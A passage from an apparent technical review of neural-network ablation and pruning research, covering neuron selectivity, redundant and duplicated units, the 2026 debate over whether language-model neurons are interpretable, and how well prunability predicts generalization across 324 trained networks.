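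Batch normalization may explain part of this disagreement. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks unless they were testing its effect. When Amjad and colleagues trained networks with batch normalization and dropout, the results were inconclusive. These networks withstood random ablation better, but ranking the neurons made little difference to the curve. One possible reason they give is that the combination makes deeper layers more redundant, so the order of removal matters less. The ranking was also a weak guide in networks with sigmoid units, which limit each neuron's output to between 0 and 1.

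Even in ReLU networks there were exceptions, such as the second layer of the Fashion-MNIST networks, where removing neurons with low KL selectivity first did more damage than removing neurons in random order. A high score within a layer is therefore a useful but imperfect sign of importance.

### Duplicated neurons and neurons that work together

Any score computed for one neuron at a time leaves out what the other neurons do. Amjad and colleagues give two simple examples of how this can go wrong.

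In the first case, two neurons always have the same output, which is highly informative about the class. Both rank as important by mutual information, but the network needs only one of them if the remaining neuron's outgoing weights are adjusted. Ablation leaves those weights unchanged, so removing one neuron can still do some damage by weakening the signal to the next layer.

The second example has two classes and two neurons that are each on half the time. The class is A when exactly one neuron is on, and B when both are on or both are off.

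| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | B |
| Off | On | A |
| On | Off | A |
| On | On | B |

If the four rows are equally common, each neuron alone has zero mutual information with the class. When neuron 1 is on, for instance, the class is still equally likely to be A or B. The two neurons together determine the class completely, but an experimenter who removes the least informative neurons first would remove both immediately.

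Another weakness of KL selectivity is that it records only the class that a neuron separates best. If one class is especially easy to recognize, every neuron in a layer might get its score from that class. Keeping only the highest-ranked neurons could then preserve detection of the easy class but leave the network unable to tell the others apart.

Trained networks seem to contain both redundancy and joint information. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the 500 neurons, starting with the highest-ranked, to destroy the network's ability to classify. But 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance, so the layer holds much more class information than the network needs. In the third hidden layer, by contrast, about 70 neurons were active. Removing them disabled the network, while removing all the others had almost no effect.

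The first layer of the same networks looks more like the two-neuron puzzle. Each neuron's output varies a lot from image to image but carries little information about the class, and removing neurons in ranked order had much the same effect as removing them at random. Amjad and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are informative mainly in combination. They suggest measuring this directly by splitting the layer's information about the class into parts that are unique to one neuron, shared by several, or available only from several together.

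### The 2026 debate about single neurons

More recent work on whether single units are meaningful is mostly about language models. Many researchers had concluded that neurons in these models are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore often trained a second model to separate the concepts and studied that model instead of the original neurons.

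Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the best-known evidence for polysemantic neurons while studying the image classifier InceptionV1. One neuron in that network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

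Cammarata and other researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. After improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata counts 99–100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable. For Qwen3-32B, a language model, each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, as two "poles". In preliminary checks, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

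These percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Cammarata acknowledges this and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Critics are more doubtful. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

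In a technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from a different Qwen model, with 35 billion weights, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They chose the weakest activations separately for each piece of text, so a neuron removed in one place could remain active in another. The result therefore does not show that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons. Filter ablation, by contrast, removes the same units for every input.

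The model is also unusual in that it uses only some of its groups of neurons, called experts, for each token (a word or part of a word). In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured what share of neurons 23 open models of various sizes must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, which has no experts, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token, so anyone who wants to explain a single prediction has more neurons to examine.

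Tigges and colleagues also tested whether a neuron's function can be described in words. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict whether the neuron would activate strongly in a given passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. Most neurons had a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were polysemantic, with more than one important role.

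Understanding a neuron requires knowing how it affects the model's output as well as what activates it. Each neuron in these models multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total that later layers take as input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examined these contributions and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

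A neuron can still contribute the same concept in unrelated situations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, but its output has a single function.

Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and found that they usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This weakens the argument from 2018 that studying selective units may be misleading because removing them does little damage. If several neurons support the same fact, removing any one may have almost no effect, even though each does something a researcher can identify.

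In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers used single neurons to detect harmful text. They selected each neuron by what activates it and what it contributes. These neurons generally performed better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

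## Same function, different ablation curve: wide and duplicated networks

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have very different ablation curves. Their test errors are identical, so no formula that converts ablation AUC into test error can be right for both. The easiest way to build such a pair is to copy a network's units. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) describe several ways to do this and measure how trained networks change as they get wider.

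### Units that wide networks can do without

A wide network has more weights than a narrow one and so more opportunity to overfit, yet its test accuracy is usually at least as good. Casper and colleagues looked for an explanation in the networks' units. They trained most of their networks at a quarter, half, one, two and four times the normal width (the number of filters or neurons per layer). These included AlexNet and a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, and an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet. They then counted two kinds of "frivolous" unit.

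Prunable units are those a network can lose with little change to its predictions. To count them, the researchers ablated random units and recorded the share of test images that kept the intact network's label, whether or not it was correct. They then estimated how many units they could remove before 20% of the labels changed. In convolutional layers, they treated each position in a feature map as a separate unit, so ablation left scattered holes in the maps rather than removing whole filters. Neighbouring positions often carry similar information, so these curves may show more robustness than filter-ablation curves would.

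A redundant unit's activation is approximately a weighted sum of other activations in the same layer. The researchers used PCA to find how many directions explain 95% of the variance in a layer's activations. If 70 directions are enough for a layer of 100 units, the layer has 30 redundant units.

The researchers summarize growth with a "gain", the factor by which a count rises when the width doubles. A gain of 2 means that frivolous units keep a constant share of the network, which they expect in untrained networks with random weights. In trained networks the gain was above 2, except for redundant units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in 56-layer residual networks trained on random labels. Even a gain slightly above 2 compounds, so a gain of 2.2 would raise a share of 40% to 59% over the four doublings from a quarter to four times the normal width. The number of other units also grew,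 but it less than doubled each time the width doubled, so a wider network does use more units.

In AlexNets that Casper and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization, the size of the random starting weights affected which kind of frivolous unit appeared. With Glorot initialization, which starts from smaller weights, wider networks were more resistant to random ablation. With He initialization, which starts from larger weights, robustness rose much less with width, but the units' activations became much more correlated, which shows that redundancy doesn't guarantee robustness. Test accuracy held up as width increased in both groups.

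Networks trained on random labels also developed frivolous units. At the normal width and above, they fitted at least 99% of the random labels, and the number of redundant units still more than doubled each time the width doubled. This complicates the idea that memorizing networks are fragile because they have no units to spare for copies. A wide enough network may be able to memorize its labels and still have redundant units, so redundancy alone is not a sign of generalization.

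Data augmentation, dropout and weight decay had only modest effects on these trends. Changing the learning rate and batch size had no discernible effect, but the researchers multiplied both by the same factor, which left their ratio unchanged. This result therefore doesn't conflict with the theory of Barsbey and colleagues, which depends on that ratio.

### Three ways to split a weight

Suppose a unit has activation 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. If we add an exact copy of the unit, the next layer receives the same input as before as long as the two outgoing weights add up to 1. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) proves that this holds in general when a network is widened by copying units, so the copies can split the original weight in any way.

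The split makes no difference while both copies are present, but it determines what happens when one is missing.

| Outgoing weights | Both copies present | First copy lost | Second copy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50.5 and −49.5 | 1 | −49.5 | 50.5 |

Casper and colleagues use the first split to build a network of double width with more prunable and more redundant units. Half of its units have no effect on the output, so all of them could be removed safely if an experimenter knew which they were. When the same fraction of units is removed at random, the units that carry the weight are lost as often as before. The network can therefore lose twice as many units, but the curve against the *fraction* removed stays the same. The researchers also describe a variant in which the units with no effect have activations unrelated to the others,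 so they are prunable but not redundant.

*Net2Net* (2015) uses the even split to turn a trained network into a wider one that computes the same function and can then continue training. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) enlarges language models in the same way, but adds a little noise so that the copies are not identical. Without noise, two copies with equal weights would receive equal updates under ordinary gradient descent and stay identical.

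Casper and colleagues call the third split weight balancing. They give the two copies the weights (*w* + *b*)/2 and (*w* − *b*)/2, where *w* is the original weight and *b* is a large number. With *w* = 1 and *b* = 100, the weights are 50.5 and −49.5. Removing either copy changes the next layer's input from 1 to about 50 or −50. If every unit has such a partner, removing any single unit causes a similarly large change on the images that activate it, and the ablation curve collapses almost at once.

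In the last layer of a classifier, *b* must also differ between classes, although Casper and colleagues describe it as a constant. The same constant for every class would raise or lower all the scores equally, so it would disrupt the ranking of the classes no more than an even split does.

### Why copies flatten the curve

We can compare all these cases with one calculation. Suppose a unit contributes *c* to a score, and *k* copies carry parts *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ that add up to *c*. If ablation removes each copy independently with probability *p*, the part that survives has

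mean = (1 − *p*) *c*

variance = *p*(1 − *p*) (*c*₁² + … + *c*ₖ²)

The mean depends only on the total, but the variance also depends on how the total is split. An even split gives the smallest variance, *p*(1 − *p*)*c*²/*k*, and the variance has no upper limit. For the weights in the table, the sum of squares is 1 for the first split, 0.5 for the even split and about 5,000 for the balanced split.

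Now take a final layer that adds up contributions without biases. The network prefers class A to class B as long as the margin, A's score minus B's, is positive. Let *m*ᵢ be what unit *i* adds to the margin, and *M* the sum of all the *m*ᵢ. If we replace every unit by *k* copies with evenly split weights, the margin after ablation has mean (1 − *p*)*M* and variance *p*(1 − *p*) Σ*m*ᵢ² / *k*. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its mean, then gives

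P(A no longer beats B) ≤ [*p* / ((1 − *p*)*k*)] × [Σ*m*ᵢ² / *M*²]

For any *p* below 1, this bound shrinks to zero as *k* grows. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno et al., 2026) proves a similar result for the score of the correct class. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui et al., 2019) bounds the damage from a small share of random failures when neighbouring neurons are similar but not identical.

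For example, if a layer has 100 units, and 60 of them each add 1 to the margin while the other 40 each subtract 1, then *M* = 20. The table gives the approximate chance that B overtakes A, with half of all ties counted as overtaking.

| Copies of each unit | 50% removed | 90% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 25% | 43% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 2% | 26% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2% |

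Performance after ablation depends mainly on how many units remain. In a network with 100 copies of each unit and 10,000 units in total, removing 99% leaves an average of 100, which perform about as well as 100 units left from 1,000.

With enough copies, accuracy stays at its original level until almost every unit is ablated, and the AUC approaches its maximum. Duplication doesn't change the test error. A network that has memorized random labels can be duplicated in the same way, and it would then have a nearly perfect ablation curve while still performing at chance on new data.

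Biases weaken this result, because ablation shrinks the units' contributions but not the biases. Once nearly all the units are ablated, the biases determine the network's answer. The argument extends layer by layer to deeper ReLU networks without biases, because shrinking all the inputs to a ReLU layer by some factor shrinks its outputs by the same factor.

### The parallel with sharp minima

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the same property of ReLU in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to argue against another proposed sign of good generalization, low sharpness at a minimum of the training loss. Researchers call such minima flat.

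Dinh and colleagues multiply the weights into a hidden ReLU layer by a positive number α and divide the weights out of it by α. The two changes cancel, so the function and its test error stay the same, but the sharpness changes. For example, a network with one hidden unit, an input of 1 and two weights of 1 outputs 1, and adding 0.01 to the first weight raises the output to 1.01. With α = 0.01, the weights become 0.01 and 100. The output is still 1, but adding 0.01 to the first weight now doubles it. Apart from degenerate cases, every minimum therefore has equivalents that generalize just as well but are arbitrarily sharp by the usual measures of curvature.

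This rescaling does not change an ablation curve, because removing a unit takes away the same contribution whatever α is. The argument that Dinh and colleagues made against sharpness therefore does not apply to ablation AUC, but duplication does change ablation AUC. Sharpness and ablation AUC both depend partly on how the weights implement a function, while generalization error depends only on the function.

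Neither construction disproves a correlation among networks that training finds. Dinh and colleagues accept that standard training tended to find flatter minima when it generalized well. They conclude that flatness needs a more careful definition and can't explain generalization by itself. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that both sharp and flat models can generalize perfectly on synthetic tasks.

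### What ordinary training produces

Ordinary networks don't contain a hundred copies of each unit, so their ablation curves could still be informative about generalization. That depends on how much redundancy varies between trained networks for reasons that have little to do with generalization.

Weight-balanced networks are probably the least realistic case. Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is about 10,000 times as large for the balanced pair as for the even split. Even without it, it is hard to see why training would produce huge weights that cancel.

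Something like even duplication happens in wide networks. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Shevchenko and Mondelli, 2019) studies training in which every neuron moves substantially, however wide the network is. In a very wide two-layer network, the trained neurons then behave almost like independent draws from one distribution, and the network averages their outputs. A random subset of *M* neurons gives nearly the same average. The paper proves that removing all the others changes the loss by at most about √(log *M* / *M*), up to a constant, if the learning rate is small enough. As in the example above, this bound depends on how many neurons remain rather than on the original width.

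They also removed half the neurons from every layer of trained networks with 12,800 neurons per layer. Test error rose by only 0.35 percentage points in a two-layer network on MNIST and 3.6 points in a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, and it rose more in narrower networks. *Mean-field analysis for heavy ball methods* (2022) reports a similar trend on MNIST in networks trained with momentum. Both teams scaled up the remaining neurons to compensate for the missing ones. Cumulative ablation does not do this, so error might rise more in an ordinary ablation curve.

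This effect of width is specific to losing units. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) flipped random bits in the stored weights of MNIST networks, and wider networks lost more accuracy. At one flip rate, accuracy dropped by nearly 40% with 1,024 neurons per layer, while a network with 64 per layer remained robust. The paper's explanation is that each neuron in a wide network adds up errors from more inputs.

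The copies that Doimo and colleagues found in trained networks differ by independent noise, so averaging over them makes the network more accurate. Exact copies would have no effect on test error. Above a critical width, the part of the test error that averaging can remove fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*W*, where *W* is the number of neurons in the last hidden layer. A random subset of those neurons did about as well as a whole network trained at the subset's width. Redundancy of this kind would improve both robustness and generalization, as one would hope if AUC is to be a useful measure.

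Doimo and colleagues saw this only with weight decay, whereas Casper and colleagues found redundant units without any regularization. The two teams used different criteria, and the units Casper and colleagues counted as redundant need not be interchangeable. A memorizing network might have many redundant units without containing interchangeable copies.

Sager and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that redundancy can change on its own. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on arithmetic modulo 31 and on combining two rearrangements of five objects. In their standard setup, some neurons receive such a weak learning signal that weight decay shrinks them until they are nearly unused. The alternative setup rescales the signals so that every neuron in the first hidden layer receives an equally strong one.

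To measure how widely a network spreads its work, they use an effective number of neurons:

(Σ *a*ⱼ)² / Σ *a*ⱼ², where *a*ⱼ is the overall size of neuron *j*'s outgoing weights

This measure equals 4 if four neurons have equal outgoing weights and the rest have none. On modular addition, the alternative raised the measure from about 154 to 254. Checks on that task indicated that both kinds of network use the same algorithm, which represents numbers as angles and adds the angles.

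The researchers then deleted up to 80% of the first hidden layer at random and computed the area under the test-accuracy curve, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Test accuracy, standard | Test accuracy, equal signals | AUC, standard | AUC, equal signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.671 | 0.771 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.680 | 0.785 |
| Multiplication | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.666 | 0.867 |
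| Combining rearrangements | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.633 |

For multiplication and rearrangements, the AUC differed widely between networks with the same test accuracy. For addition, the more robust networks were slightly less accurate, so choosing by AUC would have favoured the worse ones. As in earlier experiments, the order of removal also mattered. When the researchers removed the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first, the standard addition networks stayed above 90% accuracy until 62% of the neurons were gone, compared with 20% for the others.

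Rescaling the learning signals is unusual, but standard normalization layers had a similar effect. The addition networks had an AUC of 0.805 with batch normalization but only 0.584 with layer normalization, which rescales across the neurons of a layer instead of separately for each neuron. Both versions reached a test accuracy of 1.000. The researchers traced the lower AUC to an adjustable multiplier on each neuron, which weight decay can shrink until the neuron is nearly unused.

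In a small language model with about 30 million weights, adjusting weight decay separately for each unit improved both robustness and generalization. It left fewer units unused, raised the AUC from 0.422 to 0.489 and slightly lowered the loss on new text, from 1.378 to 1.367. I think the reply about ordinary training therefore holds only when comparing networks with the same width, normalization and training method. Networks that differ in any of these can have different AUCs for reasons unrelated to how well they generalize.

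## Robustness to pruning tested across 324 networks

To find out when robustness tracks generalization, researchers would need to vary width, depth and training method separately across many networks. Nobody seems to have done this with filter ablation. In the closest large test, which removed weights instead of filters, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) trained 324 image classifiers and checked whether the ones that could lose the most weights also generalized best (*Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*).

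Removing a weight is a much smaller change than removing a filter, because it cuts only one connection into a unit, which still responds to its other inputs. A filter with 4,608 weights might lose half of them and still detect roughly the same pattern, so a network could withstand the removal of weights but not of filters.

### Prunability

Kuhn and colleagues define a network's prunability as the smallest fraction of its weights that it can keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%:

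prunability = the smallest α for which *L*(network with a fraction α of its weights) ≤ 1.1 × *L*(intact network)

*L* is the cross-entropy loss on the training set, which is low when the network assigns high probabilities to the correct labels. Despite its name, prunability is low when a network is easy to prune. A network that needs only 20% of its weights has a prunability of 0.2.

The researchers set the unwanted weights to zero in a single step, without retraining. In the main version, they remove the weights with the smallest absolute values first, and in a second version they choose weights at random. To find the threshold, they start with 98% of the weights removed and remove fewer each time until the loss is within the limit, trying up to 50 fractions.

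Ablation AUC summarizes a whole curve, whereas prunability records one point on it. Removing the smallest weights first is similar to how Zhao and colleagues removed the least active filters first. In their experiment, too, networks with smaller generalization gaps needed a smaller share of their filters.

Prunability uses the fraction of weights a network needs because the number needed is a misleading measure of complexity when width varies. Suppose a network with 1 million weights needs 200,000 of them, and a wider one with 4 million needs 600,000. The wider network looks more complex by count but simpler by fraction (0.15 versus 0.20). Kuhn and colleagues show this pattern in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. As width increased, the number of weights needed rose, while the fraction needed and the test error fell.

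Part of the motivation was that pruned networks often do better on test data than the originals. Removing weights may explain less of this improvement than it seems to. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022), a VGG-16 network that kept every weight but went through all the retraining of a pruning procedure generalized about as well as networks pruned to a range of sizes.

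### The bound behind the measure

The theoretical motivation comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits the average test error of a network drawn at random from some distribution. The theory needs two distributions: a prior *P*, which one must fix before seeing the data, and a posterior *Q*, which may depend on training. For *m* training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

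average test error ≤ average training error + √{[KL(*Q*‖*P*) + log(*m*/δ)] / [2(*m* − 1)]}

The KL divergence here measures how far *Q* has moved from *P*. The bound is tighter when training has moved it less.

Kuhn and his coauthors use a version that David McAllester derived for dropout. To draw a network from *Q*, take the trained weights, set each one to zero with probability α, and add normal noise with variance 1 to the rest. The prior does the same but starts with every weight at zero. Since both distributions choose the zeros in the same way, only the surviving weights add to the divergence. Two normal distributions with variance 1 and means *w* apart have a divergence of *w*²/2, and each weight survives with probability 1 − α, so

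KL(*Q*‖*P*) = (1 − α)‖*w*‖² / 2, where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights

The next step is to pick the largest α that keeps the average training loss within the tolerance. Searching over *c* possible values costs an extra log *c*, which gives

average gap ≤ √{[(1 − α)‖*w*‖²/2 + log(*m*/δ) + log *c*] / [2(*m* − 1)]}

α is the fraction removed in this bound but the fraction kept in the definition of prunability. A simple network therefore has a high α in the bound and a low α in the definition.

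For example, with 50,000 training images, δ = 0.05, *c* = 50 and a hypothetical ‖*w*‖² of 10,000, the bound on the gap is 0.22 if no weights can be pruned and 0.10 if 80% can be.

Kuhn and colleagues present the bound only as motivation and say that it will be vacuous for many large networks, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than guessing. The bound also assumes a different procedure from theirs, in which weights are removed at random and noise with variance 1 is added. That noise would swamp most of the weights in a typical large network. Their measurement of prunability adds no noise, and its main version removes the smallest weights, which contribute least to ‖*w*‖². The bound depends on both the size of the weights and α, so two equally prunable networks can have very different bounds.

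### Ranking the networks

The 324 networks cover every combination of three depths, three widths, three dropout rates (0, 0.2 and 0.5), three strengths of weight decay, training with or without data augmentation, and two random starts. All were trained on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization and the same learning rate and batch size. Differences in learning rate, an obvious possible common cause in the 200-network experiment, therefore can't explain the results here.

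Kendall's rank correlation compares the networks two at a time. A pair agrees if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger generalization gap, and disagrees if it has the smaller one.

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's τ ranges from −1 to 1. With 324 networks there are 52,326 pairs, and a τ of 0.65 means that about 82% of them are in the same order on both measures. Kendall's correlation is usually lower than Spearman's on the same data. For normally distributed data, a τ of 0.65 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.84, so the figures below look worse than they should beside the 0.914 that Morcos and colleagues reported.

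The second version is the controlled average from Jiang and colleagues. It computes τ only within groups of networks that differ in a single training setting, averages the results for each setting, and then averages over the settings.

The researchers compared prunability with several rivals:

- **Random weight perturbation** measures flatness. It adds noise to each weight in proportion to the weight's size and records how much noise the network can take before its training loss rises by 10%.
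- **Training speed** adds up the training loss over all passes through the data and reverses the sign.
- **Normalized margins** measure how far the training images lie from the boundary with the second most likely class, at each layer. A linear formula then combines five statistics per layer.

| Measure | Kendall's τ, all pairs | Average over one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized margins | 0.81 | 0.33 |
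| Training speed | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Prunability | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Best single margin statistic | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Prunability with random removal | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Random weight perturbation | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Number of weights | −0.09 | −0.10 |

Margins had an advantage because their linear formula is fitted to the generalization gaps of trained networks, so using it requires a set of networks with known test errors. The best single margin statistic did about as well as prunability.

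Choosing weights by size instead of at random made a modest difference (0.65 versus 0.58, with a standard error of 0.037), but in the filter experiments, changing the order of removal could reverse the result.

### How much of the result is dropout?

The scores for single settings show where the 0.65 comes from.

| Setting varied | Prunability | Random weight perturbation | Normalized margins |
|---|---|---|---|
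| Dropout rate | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Depth | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Width | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Data augmentation | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Prunability ranked networks well when they differed in dropout rate, weakly when they differed in depth or width, and no better than chance when they differed in augmentation or weight decay. When the dropout comparison is excluded, prunability's average score over the other four settings is 0.10. Random weight perturbation, which measures flatness, averages 0.12 over the same four, so prunability no longer outperforms flatness.

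A rough calculation shows how high a measure could score by detecting only the dropout rate. Each of the three dropout rates was used in 108 networks, so 34,992 of the 52,326 pairs, or 67%, differ in dropout rate. If a higher rate always meant a smaller gap, such a measure would have a τ of 0.67, slightly above that of prunability. The gaps at different dropout rates surely overlap, so its actual τ would be somewhat lower. But when Jiang and colleagues compared networks that differed only in dropout rate, higher dropout almost always went with a smaller gap (τ = 0.97).

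Dropout trains a network to work with parts missing, so it should make the network easier to prune. It protected even networks trained on shuffled labels against ablation, up to the dropout rate. Dropout could therefore both reduce the generalization gap and make a network easier to prune, without either effect causing the other.

However, margins and training speed, which don't involve removing anything, also got their highest scores when dropout varied (0.83 and 0.81). Dropout may have changed the gap more than the other settings did, which would make pairs that differed in dropout easier for any measure to rank. In either case, the 0.65 mostly reflects dropout and is little evidence of how well prunability would rank networks trained at the same dropout rate.

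Random variation between training runs also lowers the scores for single settings. To estimate this effect, Jiang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the true gaps of their 2,187 main networks and treated the noisy gaps as a measure. This measure scored 0.44 over all pairs and 0.26 on the average over single settings. Prunability scored 0.65 and 0.22, so noise probably does not explain its whole drop. The comparison is rough because the two collections of networks differ.

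Noise is an especially poor explanation for the score of 0.01 on data augmentation. Jiang and colleagues noticed that networks trained with augmentation consistently tended to generalize better than those trained without it. A good measure should easily predict which network in such a pair generalizes better, yet none of the measures that Kuhn and his coauthors tested scored above 0.12 on these pairs. Recomputing the overall correlation for only the 108 networks without dropout would be a useful check.

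### Conditional mutual information

A correlation can't show whether prunability itself has anything to do with generalization, so Kuhn and colleagues used another test from the study by Jiang and his coauthors. The test takes pairs of networks whose training settings are partly known and measures how much it helps to know which network has the higher prunability when guessing which has the larger generalization gap. The score is the share of the remaining uncertainty that this knowledge removes, from 0 to 1. The test tries every choice of up to two known settings and keeps the lowest score.

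Prunability scored 0.032 and normalized margins 0.176. The researchers conclude that a direct causal connection is somewhat less likely for prunability. A low score does not rule one out, because in the networks of Jiang and colleagues even the true generalization gap with noise of 0.05 scored only 0.050. The test also ignores the direction of a correlation, so a measure based on the size of the weights scored 0.061, nearly twice as much as prunability, even though it ranked the networks largely backwards (τ = −0.61).

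Kuhn and his coauthors ran the same test between prunability and competing measures to see whether prunability duplicated an existing one. It shared the most information with random weight perturbation (0.045) and much less with margins (0.012). This makes sense, since pruning is one way of perturbing weights.

To compare pruning with random weight changes, the researchers pruned an 18-layer residual network, then separately shifted the original weights by a random amount of the same overall size. Pruning raised the training loss more, but it sometimes lowered the test loss, which the random shifts did not. The researchers suspect this explains why prunability did better, though pruning did not lower the test loss in the second architecture they tried.

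### Double descent

In some experiments, test loss falls as networks get wider, then rises, then falls again. Many measures of complexity don't track this pattern, called double descent, because they simply grow with width. The pattern is also a useful test of prunability because only width varies, so differences in dropout rate can't produce the result.

Kuhn and colleagues trained convolutional networks of 32 widths on CIFAR-100, with five random starts, and repeated the experiment with 18-layer residual networks. The table gives Kendall's τ, with a standard error of 0.06.

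| Measure | Convolutional, test loss | Convolutional, test error | Residual, test loss | Residual, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prunability | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Random weight perturbation | 0.14 | −0.22 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Margins | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Training speed | −0.29 | −0.94 | −0.47 | −0.94 |

In the convolutional networks, prunability tracked test loss better than any other measure did, but its correlation with test error was only 0.13, and margins tracked error better. Loss and error can differ because loss depends on how confident a network is in its mistakes, while error only counts them. The correlation with error is therefore more relevant for predicting how often a network will be wrong. In the residual networks, prunability tracked both loss and error fairly well, but random weight perturbation did almost as well.

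The results for training speed show how misleading a high correlation can be. Among the 324 networks, those that trained faster tended to have larger gaps (0.71), but in the double-descent experiments, those that trained faster had lower test error (−0.94). This is likely because dropout slows training and extra width speeds it up, while both improve generalization. The sign of the correlation would then depend on which setting the experimenters vary.

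### How other measures have fared

Prunability's dependence on the choice of networks is typical. One of the best of the more than 40 measures that Jiang and colleagues tested was a form of sharpness, which measures how small a change to the weights, relative to their size, can do a fixed amount of damage in the worst direction. Its τ was 0.48 over all pairs and 0.52 when averaged over single settings. Unlike prunability, it did worst on dropout (0.15) and well on depth, learning rate and weight decay.

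When Jiang and his coauthors used random directions instead of the worst one, the correlation for dropout was −0.22. A very similar measure in the 324-network study had a correlation of +0.52 for dropout. Jiang's team set the tolerance at a training error of 10%, while Kuhn's team let training loss rise by 10% of its original value. One team stopped training at a fixed loss and the other after a fixed number of passes through the data. Differences like these may be enough to change the sign of the correlation.

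Averages can hide such failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that a theory should be judged by its worst result, because it should hold in every setting it claims to cover. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks, ignoring differences in error too small to distinguish from noise. Every measure predicted the wrong direction of change in error, with every random start, for at least one change of settings.

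Their networks did not use dropout, and they give this as one reason their conclusions differ from the earlier study's. A collection like theirs would leave out dropout, the setting on which prunability did best. They also found that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths showed a difference in error larger than the noise, so a score of 0.16 for width is hard to interpret.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, look for measures that change when the test error does not. One example is the path norm, computed by multiplying the squared weights along each route from input to output, adding up the products and taking the square root. They trained a 50-layer residual network on pictures of clothing. With small training sets, lowering the learning rate of the Adam optimizer from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from around 0.1 to at least 100,000, while the test error barely changed.

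They want anyone who proposes a measure to check how it responds to the optimizer and learning rate, whether it tracks the difficulty of the data, and whether it stabilizes once training error reaches zero. Prunability could have trouble with the last check because training loss usually keeps falling after training error reaches zero. The permitted 10% rise in loss then shrinks in absolute terms, so prunability might drift even though the network's predictions stay the same.

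Task difficulty affects how much a network can be pruned. In *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025), removing 99% of the weights caused no measurable loss of performance in most small networks trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Performance fell slightly in networks trained on the harder task of distinguishing 4s from 9s. Prunability values from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

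A network's prunability can also change while the function it computes stays the same. The rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used to argue against sharpness as a measure of generalization can make nearly all the weights in one layer small. Magnitude pruning then removes those weights first, at least when it ranks the weights of the whole network together. Random pruning doesn't have this problem because it ignores the size of the weights.

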